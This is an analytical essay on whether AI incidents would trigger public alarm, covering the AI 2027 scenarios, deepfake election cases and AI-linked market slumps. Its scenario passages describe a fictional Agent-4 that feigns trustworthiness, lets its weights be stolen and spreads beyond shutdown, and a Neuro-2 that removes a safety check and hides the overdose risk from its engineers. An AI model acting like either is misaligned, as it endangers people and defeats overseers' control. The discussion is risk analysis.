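*AI 2027* uses a leak because its danger is hidden from outsiders. Agent-4 never tries to escape, since it can gain more by seeming trustworthy and designing its own successor. When an AI system schemes this well, the public can only learn of it from an insider. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, also had first-hand experience of going public as an insider. The New York Times covered his break with OpenAI, as Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

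The nearest real parallel to the leak in *AI 2027* came on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) reported that by the next afternoon politicians of both parties were also raising the alarm in Washington, where the Hugging Face break-in had already caused worry. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who still works there, publicly agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance over the next decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, said he shared the fear of AI rapidly improving itself. In *AI 2027* the industry responds to the leak by insisting that an arms race is under way, so the real insiders were more divided than the fictional ones.

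Fortune (2026) asked why earlier departures drew so little response. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, there was no public backlash for his warning to build on, and data centres were not yet a political issue. Both had changed by 2026. This agrees with *AI 2027*, where the leak works because people already distrust AI, and with Kingdon's view that events are not enough on their own. However, Coxon made an accusation, while the fictional whistleblower leaked test results about a particular system. A month later, AI executives still thought regulation had no chance of passing.

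### Four deaths in intensive care

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with two main changes. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when its developers move against it.

The first public shock comes in May and June 2027, under the heading "A Fatal Warning Shot". A hospital network asks Neuro-2, a model made by OpenBrain's rival NeuroMorph, to update the software in its medicine-dispensing machines. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that is rarely triggered. Weeks later, the machines dispense extra doses at a busy time and four intensive care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers conclude from the model's logs that it knew about the overdose risk and went ahead without telling any of the engineers.

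People have already been angry for months about unemployment and suicides that they link to AI. Protests break out in several states, and NeuroMorph withdraws the model. Congress passes a "long-debated" bill that requires leading AI companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for security tests, and it approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. In Kingdon's terms, the policy was ready and a window opened for it. The scenario leaves unclear whether the public learns what the logs contained. If it doesn't, the protests are a response to the deaths alone, and only specialists learn the more worrying fact that the model knowingly took the risk.

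NeuroMorph responds by raising the share of its computing power spent on safety from 4% to 9%. But OpenBrain, which is building the more dangerous system, Agent-4, doesn't slow down. In early October Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. When a whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4's misalignment on 10 October, the President orders OpenBrain and a rival company to have their models test each other. The results suggest that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and he orders every running copy of it shut down. By then the stolen copy is in China. It spreads to computers around the world, and in November Agent-4 arranges for its weights to appear on public websites.

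Both shocks in this story produce a stronger response than the leak does in *AI 2027*, but this is weak evidence that real shocks would. The story starts from the assumption of a somewhat more competent US government, which partly explains the new law.

### Repeated alarms, or a stall

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the US and China delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the means are slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread over more companies and countries.

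In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that several "Mythos moments" convince the US government that it is losing control. The phrase borrows the name of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos and appears to mean the arrival of systems whose abilities alarm officials. Washington still doesn't slow down alone, because its analysts insist that China would carry on, so the solution is a joint regulatory regime with China. The scenario describes what its authors think should happen, which requires the alarms to work, so the alarms' success cannot be read as a forecast.

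*Plateau*, one of several possible AI futures described by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has no shock. By 2026 a shortage of data limits progress and models still fumble basic reasoning, so AI settles into useful but narrow jobs. Progress has not stalled this way, and Axios describes "breathtaking leaps" in AI's autonomy and hacking ability over the past year. CFG wrote its scenarios to cover a range of possibilities, so the inaccuracy of this one is little evidence about the others.

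### What the companies rehearse

AI companies' own exercises start after the shock. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story from 9 October 2026, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through the public and political revolt that would follow a catastrophic AI event. They most expect a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. The attack might come from a swarm of agents that escapes from a company's internal tests, or from a person who finds an unexpected use for a model already on the market.

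Many industry insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. Axios also reported that many top researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable. OpenAI's spokesperson rejected that description of its exercises: "These scenarios are not treated as inevitable, but are meant to help us prepare". Anthropic declined to comment. The insiders are anonymous, and "many" could be a dozen or a hundred, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their estimate. Not all security specialists share their alarm. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reported that Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet "far-fetched".

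The event executives fear most also differs from the one they expect. Axios' *AI titans' biggest private fear* (2026) found that almost all of the AI leaders it asked in private named a deadly pathogen, though the article calls this plausible rather than likely. Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out* (2026), a briefing for chief executives, lists both events as the most likely forms of a catastrophe within 18 months.

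The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move quickly to shut down AI and then run into obstacles. Congress may not understand the technology, the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure, and anyone can already download models that could do harm. Some Democrats want to ban superintelligence or pause advanced development. A mandatory kill switch has support from both parties and some companies, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system.

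The companies put most of their effort into educating members of Congress now, so that they can influence which laws politicians turn to after the disaster. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs work the same way, preparing a solution and waiting for the problem. The companies therefore have an interest in which remedy looks obvious when the disaster happens, and campaigners for a pause will need their own draft laws ready by then.

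### The outcome or only the mood

In *AI 2027*, the leak changes the mood enormously but has little effect on the course of events. It puts government officials on the committee, which faces the same choice the company faced in September, with the same rival two months behind. In one ending, Agent-4 learns to hide better, so the leak may even leave its overseers worse off. In the other, the leak helps to save the situation. On this account, the shock creates a chance to reconsider the decision, with government officials now taking part.

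In the version with the four deaths, the law and the money are real changes, and the later shutdown goes further than any government action in the race ending of *AI 2027*. These measures come too late to contain Agent-4, which has already let a copy of itself out. *Plan A* is the only one of these stories in which alarm leads to a lasting slowdown, and that depends on China's agreement. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay has neither the alarm nor the slowdown.

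Rivalry with China is the main obstacle to a response in all three of the later stories. One small group of forecasters wrote all three, so their agreement is closer to one opinion than to three. The company planners name other obstacles, chiefly the economy and the models already in circulation. If those matter more, a treaty with China would not be enough for alarm to lead to control.

### Why a story wants one event

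A plot needs a point at which the characters learn something and have to choose. *AI 2027* is built around one, since readers pick an ending just after the leak and the resulting committee hearings. A gradual harm is much harder to use this way. Propaganda gets worse between the 2024 and 2026 entries in *What 2026 looks like*, but there is no scene where anyone must decide what to do about it, and a reader could easily forget that it is the story's main danger.

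Writing a scenario forwards is meant to keep a chosen ending from shaping the events. *AI 2027* (2025) reports that it was written without a particular ending in mind. Its second ending, however, was written to show a more hopeful outcome, so at least that part started from a chosen result. Kokotajlo used much the same method for *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), which has no warning shot, and for *AI 2027*, which has a front-page scandal. The difference probably partly reflects both what he learned about AI in between and the longer story's need for a climax.

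Adding detail to a story also makes it less likely to be true, but readers tend to judge it more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk research, Lifland describes a trade-off, since vague claims are more likely to be true but a specific hypothesis is worth having even if it is improbable. Suppose that the October scandal requires five things: the model is misaligned, researchers find signs of it, someone leaks them, the public is already hostile, and the government takes only partial control. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, all five would happen about 33% of the time. Specifying the month or a vote count would lower the probability further.

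*AI 2027* also tells readers outright that Agent-4 is misaligned, an advantage they won't have in real life. This makes the six committee members who vote to continue look foolish, although they have seen only a few odd test results and an argument about what these mean. A real leak will probably seem less conclusive than the fictional one, and people who expect the same certainty may dismiss a true warning.

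Kokotajlo defends the method by arguing that writing out each step reveals holes in a plot, or shows that something that sounded crazy is coherent. He told Collier that stories complement ordinary forecasts and don't replace them. Stories also reach people whom forecasts don't. For example, Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. But the story's wide readership makes it harder to treat later expectations as independent. The insiders' window of six to twelve months runs from April to October 2027, which includes both the fictional hospital deaths and the fictional leak. They may have reached that window from their own evidence, though many people in the industry know the story.

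Journalists reshape events too. Axios's example of damage already done is a campaign against South Korean financial firms, in which a human hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal bank customers' data. NDTV kept the hacker but toned down the predictions, describing an incident that many had called inevitable as one that some consider a serious possibility. Digital Trends wrote that "rogue AI agents reportedly hit two banks" before mentioning an attacker who leaned on AI tools. That wording turned a case of misuse into one of agents out of control, which is the story that readers of AI scenarios have learned to expect.

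## Deepfakes and election crises

An election crisis of this type happens when fabricated audio or video, or automated persuasion on a huge scale, changes an election or makes many people believe that it did. The best-known tool is the *deepfake*, a recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they never did. The definition includes the belief because a country can lose confidence in a result even if no fake changed it.

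Accounts of these cases often conflate three claims. The first is that a fake circulated, which investigators can usually determine from posting times and view counts. The second is that it changed votes, which is much harder to show because it requires comparing people who saw the fake with similar people who didn't. The third is that voters lost trust in the result, which may happen even if no votes changed.

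### Slovakia, September 2023

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake video spread on Telegram. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place. The video was a still picture with poor audio and subtitles.

*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traces how the video spread. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it to his Telegram channel, where it got about 13,000 views. Around three o'clock a former MP, Peter Marček, put it on Facebook, where his posts got about 50,000 more. The police published a warning about an hour later, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP published theirs shortly before 10 p.m. AFP's fact-checker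 put the total at more than 100,000 views, with another 30,000 from one Instagram post. The media regulator alerted the platforms. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok blocked or deleted copies, but the video stayed up on Telegram.

After the fake circulated, Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, beat Šimečka, and The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said an altered video had "swung" the election. Much of the case for this was that Šimečka had led in the exit polls. But exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so any votes the fake changed should have shown up in them too. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, better explain the gap between the exit polls and the result by arguing that Fico's distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. They also point to years of pro-Kremlin messaging, weariness with the war in Ukraine,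 and a government that only 18% of Slovaks trusted. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, written in early 2024, instead gives the fake a key role in rousing disenchanted voters, but calls its analysis speculative for lack of data.

Many Slovak voters already feared election fraud (54% in a survey cited by Kőváry Sólymos), and Fico's party had campaigned on the subject. Fico won, so his supporters had no reason to dispute the result. If Šimečka had won, they could have pointed to a recording in which he appeared to plan to rig the election. A legal ban on election coverage just before the vote had made the recording harder for the press to rebut.

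### New Hampshire, January 2024

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a phone call from a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It urged them to "save your vote for the November election". The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, describes how the operation worked. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. A street magician made the recording for $150 with commercial voice software, and a calling firm placed 9,581 calls. Kramer had the calls display the phone number of a former state party chair who was running a write-in campaign for Biden.

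Biden won as a write-in candidate. Kramer told an interviewer that the calls had not suppressed turnout and pointed to the wide margin (Fortune, 2024). The margin shows that the calls didn't change the winner, but they may still have kept some people at home. The White House said the day after the calls that they were fake, and nobody seriously disputed the result.

Just eighteen days after the calls, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" covered AI-made voices. But the agency fined Kramer $6 million under a law against falsifying caller ID, which applies whatever the call contains. In June 2025, a state jury acquitted him of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025). His lawyers had argued that the national party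 did not recognise the primary, that the message never gave Biden's name, and that Biden was not a declared candidate. Kramer says he won't pay the fine. The company that transmitted the calls settled for $1 million.

Kramer testified that he had meant the call as a warning about AI, his "one good deed this year". If so, it was a staged demonstration whose audience didn't know it was staged, and it worked only briefly. The FCC was still writing further AI rules when Donald Trump won the presidency, and Ramer reports that the agency has since shown signs of loosening regulation instead.

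### Romania, December 2024

Romania's case had the largest legal consequence, but AI's role in it is the hardest to establish. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu v. Romania*. Two days later the president declassified intelligence notes on the campaign. On 6 December, two days before the second round, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the whole election.

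The notes described manipulation of TikTok, suspicious payments and interference by a foreign state, according to Verfassungsblog (2024), a site on constitutional law. Stiripesurse's *Constitutional Court of Romania annuls entire electoral process in presidential elections* puts spending on Georgescu's TikTok campaign at one million euros, though he had declared a campaign budget of zero.

OSW's *Romania* (2024), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, quotes the court as saying in its ruling that Georgescu had used "non-transparent and election code-violating digital technologies, as well as artificial intelligence". But Dobrescu's legal summary, *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (2025), lists the concrete complaints as misuse of social media algorithms, campaign material without the required labels, preferential treatment by platforms, and undeclared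 money. It mentions no deepfake and gives no example of what the AI did. The court named AI among the means of an unfair campaign, but it is wrong on this evidence to say that a deepfake overturned a Romanian election.

The annulment also became a reason for distrust. The Polish institute PISM (2024) reported that the prime minister supported it, while Georgescu and two far-right parties called it a judicial coup. Whether Romanians thought someone had tampered with the election, and who, depended a good deal on which candidate they supported.

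### The US midterms, November 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, found close to 300 made with AI before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $187 million on them, up from about $50,000 on AI-made ads in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won in a Democratic landslide that many polls had predicted.

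In KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), strategists in both parties said the ads had made little impression, and a Democratic strategist thought many were too absurd to work. A programmer in Dallas remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but could recall nothing else about the ads he had seen. This is reasonable evidence that the ads didn't decide the election, but weaker evidence that they had no effect, since Republicans faced discontented voters and might have lost by more without the ads. Judging the ads by election results would also mean crediting AI with Ken Paxton's win in the Texas Republican primary, which came after an AI-generated ad supporting him showed his rival dancing with a Democratic congresswoman.

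Foreign operations reached few people. Three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew attention mainly from their own circles, and an Iranian operation placed about 100 articles under invented bylines, most of them about US–Iranian relations. CNA's experts warned that other operations may be discovered later.

About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, though not all require a disclaimer, and there is no comprehensive federal standard. *When Seeing Isn't Believing*, a Jewish Exponent editorial, noted that only about a quarter of the 220 AI ads counted by October had disclosed the use of AI. A University of California San Diego poll found 61% of Americans concerned that deepfakes had affected the election, but this concern did not lead to any broad refusal to accept the result.

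### What persuasion experiments can show

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence on the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted. Traditional sources of influence overshadowed it, and mass persuasion is hard for anyone.

Experiments on one-to-one persuasion look much more alarming. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, paid online participants rated their agreement with a statement on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes,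 and participants weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

AI shifted people's ratings 8.2 points further than members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and still trailed by about 4 points. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

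The advantage seems to come from how much the AI writes. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', its lead disappeared. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and 12 with it, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

None of this measures an election. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure how anyone voted, and the volunteers had agreed to sit through a long conversation with a stranger, which most voters wouldn't. No rival campaign was answering back. The effect also faded. When the team surveyed 2,782 participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. (Human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.)

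Reach matters at least as much. Suppose a campaign drew one voter in a hundred into such a conversation just before polling day, and one in ten of those switched sides. That would move 0.1% of the votes and change the margin by 0.2 points, enough to decide only a very close race. The campaign would also leave no recording to expose, so if AI does change an election this way, there may be no event to notice.

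### Why the alarm did not last

The simplest explanation for the public's mostly muted reaction is that deepfakes have done little harm so far. Nobody has shown that one changed the result of a national election, so the reaction may be justified. But three other things would dampen alarm even if a deepfake did serious harm.

People had expected something far worse. The Munich Security Conference noted that the World Economic Forum ranked AI-generated misinformation as the second most likely cause of a global crisis in 2024, and The Fulcrum recalled in *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election". After such forecasts, 9,581 phone calls seem anticlimactic. A fake doesn't surprise people who believed the forecasts, and when little follows, the doubters feel confirmed. MIRI's requirement that a warning shot be unexpected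 applies well here.

Partisans also disagree about who gained or who was cheated. In Romania, one side believed the election had been rescued, while the other believed it had been stolen. In the United States, Republican campaigns used AI ads far more than Democratic ones, yet 66% of Republicans were concerned about deepfakes' influence, compared with 58% of Democrats. This shared concern may not lead to agreement on a remedy, because each side may be thinking of the other's fakes or a foreign government's.

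De Nadal and Jančárik describe the *liar's dividend*, the benefit a liar gets when the public is so sceptical that he can dismiss true evidence as fabricated. They also describe the reverse, in which politicians share a deepfake and claim to believe it. Checking is difficult in both cases. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, most popular chatbots could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. As a result, the public may not agree on whether a recording is fake.

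### A case that would break the pattern

A fake would be more likely to cause lasting alarm if it arrived too late to be corrected, in a race decided by a few thousand votes. It would probably concern how or where to vote. It would also have to leave records that let investigators measure its effect. The New Hampshire case came close. Kramer's call list identified the targets, and American states record who voted, so researchers could compare turnout among the people he called with turnout among similar people he didn't. If turnout was clearly lower among the people called, and the lost votes exceeded the winning margin, the result would be very hard to dismiss.

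The losing side's complaint would also need support from people who had benefited from the fake, or a ruling that both sides accepted. A court annulled Romania's election, but the two sides did not both accept the ruling. Alternatively, an AI agent could run a persuasion campaign that nobody asked for. Each party could then blame the AI without conceding anything to the other, which has not been possible in any case so far.

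For a plausible first case, closer to Slovakia or New Hampshire than to this one, the ratings are:

- Visibility: high. Journalists already watch elections closely, and the major American networks reported the fake Biden call within a day. Doubt about who won a national election would reach nearly every adult in the country.
- Attribution: medium. People would accept that someone had used AI, but most would blame the campaign, consultant or foreign state behind it at least as much, and some would deny that the material was fake.
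- Emotional resonance: medium. Supporters of the losing side would be furious, while others would find the matter worrying or merely political. There would probably be no victims to photograph, and many fakes are easy to laugh at.

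## Market crashes linked to AI

People use "AI crash" for three events. In a *trading crash*, automated systems buy and sell in ways that drive prices down. In a *false-news scare*, AI-made content frightens traders into selling. In an *AI-share slump*, investors decide that AI companies are worth less than they had thought. AI or automation causes the first two, whereas in a slump AI is only what people have invested in. But households are more likely to feel a slump, because AI companies now make up so much of the stock market.

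### How automated selling feeds on itself

The standard example of a trading crash is the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, which involved simple programs and nothing that people would now call AI. US share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon, amid worries about Greek debt, when they dropped a further 5 to 6% within minutes. The staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the sequence in a report that September:

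1. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, and it ignored price and time.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They avoid holding much for long, so within minutes they were selling too.
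3. They then passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
4. This churning raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, although real buyers were disappearing.
5. The price swings made many other automated systems pause. With few serious offers left, some shares changed hands for a cent.

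At 2.45 p.m. a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped futures trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to rise, and by about 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier levels. The Dow Jones index, which had been down almost 1,000 points (about 9%), closed 3.2% lower. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at the most extreme prices.

Such a loop can be mild one day and severe the next, depending on how far each round of selling pushes prices down. Suppose each 1% fall triggers automatic sales that push prices down by another 0.5%, which triggers more sales, and so on. An initial fall of 2% then grows to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 4%. If the extra push is 0.9% instead, the total is 20%. At 1% or more, the selling continues until buyers return or someone halts trading.

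Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a software error. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of the firm's eight servers, and new orders triggered old code still on that server. While processing 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and traded 397 million shares. Knight survived only because outside investors rescued it. Some share prices swung wildly, but the loss fell almost entirely on the firm, and hardly anyone outside finance remembers the accident.

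### The fake explosion at the Pentagon

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture purporting to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Accounts with paid verification badges shared it, including one posing as Bloomberg News. Specialists thought the picture was probably AI-generated, pointing to a fence that blended into the crowd barriers. The S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, as the local fire department said there had been no explosion.

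The timing suggests that the picture caused the dip, though moves of 0.3% are common on ordinary days. False reports can also move markets without AI. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value, a larger drop than the one that followed the picture, and regained it within minutes. AI makes such fakes easier to produce, and a series of them timed to coincide with real bad news might do more damage.

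### When AI shares fall

On 27 January 2025, shares of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a capable model that it said it had trained cheaply, and investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the next day.

The slump in November 2026 was much broader. On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025, and Nvidia fell 9.3%, according to WSVN's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, an Associated Press report. Gioino's *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (2026) put the loss at $3 trillion in its headline. WLRN's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) reported that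 on 20 November the S&P 500 fell another 3.7% and Nvidia 13.8%. Five days later the Nasdaq, which is dominated by technology companies, was briefly 20% below its record close, according to *Nasdaq sinks about 4 percent* (2026).

These reports attribute the slump to doubts that spending on chips and data centres would pay off, expensive borrowing, and the victories of Democrats who might pause data-centre construction. None of them blames an AI system. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) adds a leadership crisis at Nvidia, whose chief executive lost his job and was back within weeks, and "circular financing", in which AI companies fund customers who then buy from them. Hostility to AI therefore helped cause the slump, whereas a warning shot is supposed to be an event that causes such hostility.

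The slump also set off automated selling. Portfolio.hu's *Kimondta az egyik legnagyobb befektetési bank* (2026), a Hungarian report, cites Goldman Sachs estimates that trend-following funds, which buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, had sold $57 billion of shares in a month. Goldman expected them to sell another $28.6 billion in the following week even if prices rose, and up to $80.6 billion if prices kept falling, a difference of as much as $52 billion.

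Urbahn (2026), in *Ad-hoc*, a commentary for the German bank Berenberg, described two further feedback loops. When prices began to swing more widely, funds that limit their risk had to cut their holdings. They sold assets of all kinds, so even gold and copper fell by almost 10%. Dealers who had sold investors insurance against a fall also had to sell index futures to protect themselves, which pushed prices lower. Apart from the news about Nvidia and some remarks by Federal Reserve officials, Urbahn saw little that week to justify the fall.

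These sales are small beside a loss of $3 trillion in a day, though a sale can move prices by far more than its own size when buyers are scarce. They probably deepened the slump without starting it. They also followed old, simple rules, so calling November a crash caused by AI traders would be misleading. The Bank of England had described the danger quite accurately four months earlier, when it said that a reassessment of AI's prospects could cause shares to fall and that borrowing and crowded, trend-driven positions might amplify the fall, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

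By 1 December the S&P 500 had recovered to 5.3% below its October record, after briefly falling more than 11% below it, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). AI shares dropped again on 4 December. The S&P 500 still ended that day up 6.6% for the year, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026).

### AI traders that act alike

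A future trading crash might happen without a faulty program. If many firms rent the same few AI models and feed them the same news, the models may all sell at the same moment, even if each sale is sensible on its own. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* raised this concern in April 2025. It also warned that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely.

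In *Agents of change*, a June speech, the Bank's deputy governor Breeden (2026) said agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their goals drift from what their owners intended. She suggested markets might need "kill switches" to stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. But she considered AI-assisted hacking the more immediate danger to financial stability, and said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for low-risk tasks such as research.

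In the autumn, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous traders could also collude and threaten liquidity, the ease with which people can buy and sell without moving the price (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later in November the committee said that harm could arise even when every agent worked as intended. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports this alongside an October survey of British financial firms. Of those that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered every use of agents, so the share of firms that let them trade freely may be below 2%.

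Experiments give the regulators mixed support. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which trading programs learned by trial and error. The programs learned to compete less with one another and earned more than they would have in a competitive market, although they could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate. In some versions they sustained this by punishment. When the price suggested that one program was trading too aggressively, the others also traded aggressively for a while, which lowered everyone's profits. The reduced competition made prices less accurate and the market less liquid, which is harmful, but it did not cause a crash.

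*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put language models in the kind of experimental market where human volunteers tend to create large price bubbles, and such bubbles did not appear. The models' strategies relied more on the asset's underlying value and varied less than the humans' strategies. A crowd of similar, sensible traders may keep prices steady in normal times, but leave nobody willing to buy when they all react to the same bad news. Much could also depend on the instructions, since a model that a firm tells to maximise profit may follow the crowd when it would otherwise have trusted its own information.

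Central banks are now running their own tests. After British MPs accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, it replied that it was already running simulations to study herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, are also having language models manage portfolios in a simulated market, according to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). The BIS plans to compare the models with agents that follow simple rules, and to study what makes them move together and how much they amplify a shock. The project was still under way in June 2026.

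### Why small crashes are soon forgotten

Share prices at the close on 6 May 2010 showed a bad day, but not a historic one. A loss that disappears in half an hour hurts the few people who traded during it, and it leaves no physical damage to photograph. The explanation is also hard to retell, because it depends on futures contracts, trading volumes and the difference between a buyer who wants to keep shares and one who will sell them seconds later.

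People also kept arguing about the cause. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected to the official account, noting that the fund's sales made up less than 9% of trading while they lasted. In 2015, five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large fake orders that had contributed to it. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to faking orders, though many economists doubted that one man could explain the crash. By then, little public anger about the crash remained, whatever its cause was found to be.

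Regulators did act after the flash crash. Within weeks, the SEC approved automatic trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far, and later that year it required brokers to control the risks of their automated orders. Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC punished under that rule. Regulators could act without public alarm because the fixes were cheap and the industry also wanted markets that worked. This precedent is less encouraging for dangers whose remedies would cost AI companies a great deal.

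A crash would have to cost households much more than November's did for people to remember it. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey found that 58% of American families owned shares, mostly through pension accounts, and that the typical holding among them was worth about $52,000. November's 11% fall would have reduced that holding by about $5,700 on paper, and much of the loss was recovered within a fortnight. American consumer sentiment rose that month, according to WLRN, helped by cheaper petrol and better expectations for business after the election.

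Past market falls give a rough idea of the threshold. The S&P 500 fell by about 25% in 2022, and no major financial reform followed. It fell by 57% between 2007 and 2009, when US unemployment reached 10% and millions of people lost their homes, and Congress rewrote much of financial law in 2010. Two cases are too few to set an exact threshold, and the lost jobs and homes probably mattered more than share prices. A plausible minimum is a fall of about 50% that lasts more than a year and causes job losses. A shorter crisis might have the same effect if people could not withdraw their money, since that would also affect the 42% of families who own no shares.

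Even then, people might not take the crash as a warning about dangerous AI. The S&P 500 fell by almost half after the dot-com boom ended in 2000. People blamed dishonest executives rather than the internet, so the main law that followed, in 2002, dealt with accounting fraud after the collapse of the energy company Enron. After a long slump in AI shares, people would probably blame reckless investors and companies that had promised too much. Many might conclude that AI was weaker than its makers claimed, which would make warnings about its power harder to believe.

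A plausible first case would look much like November 2026, with AI shares leading the fall, automated selling deepening it, and prices recovering much of the loss within weeks. The ratings for such a case are:

- Visibility: high. A fall of several per cent in a day leads the news in many countries, and anyone with a pension account can look up the loss.
- Attribution: medium. AI would be in every headline, but mostly as a bad investment. People would blame companies, politicians or interest rates at least as much, and proof that AI agents had driven the selling could take investigators months.
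- Emotional resonance: low. Most people would find a short slump technical, and it would have no obvious victims. Lost jobs or frozen bank accounts would raise this rating quickly.

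## Cyberattacks carried out with AI

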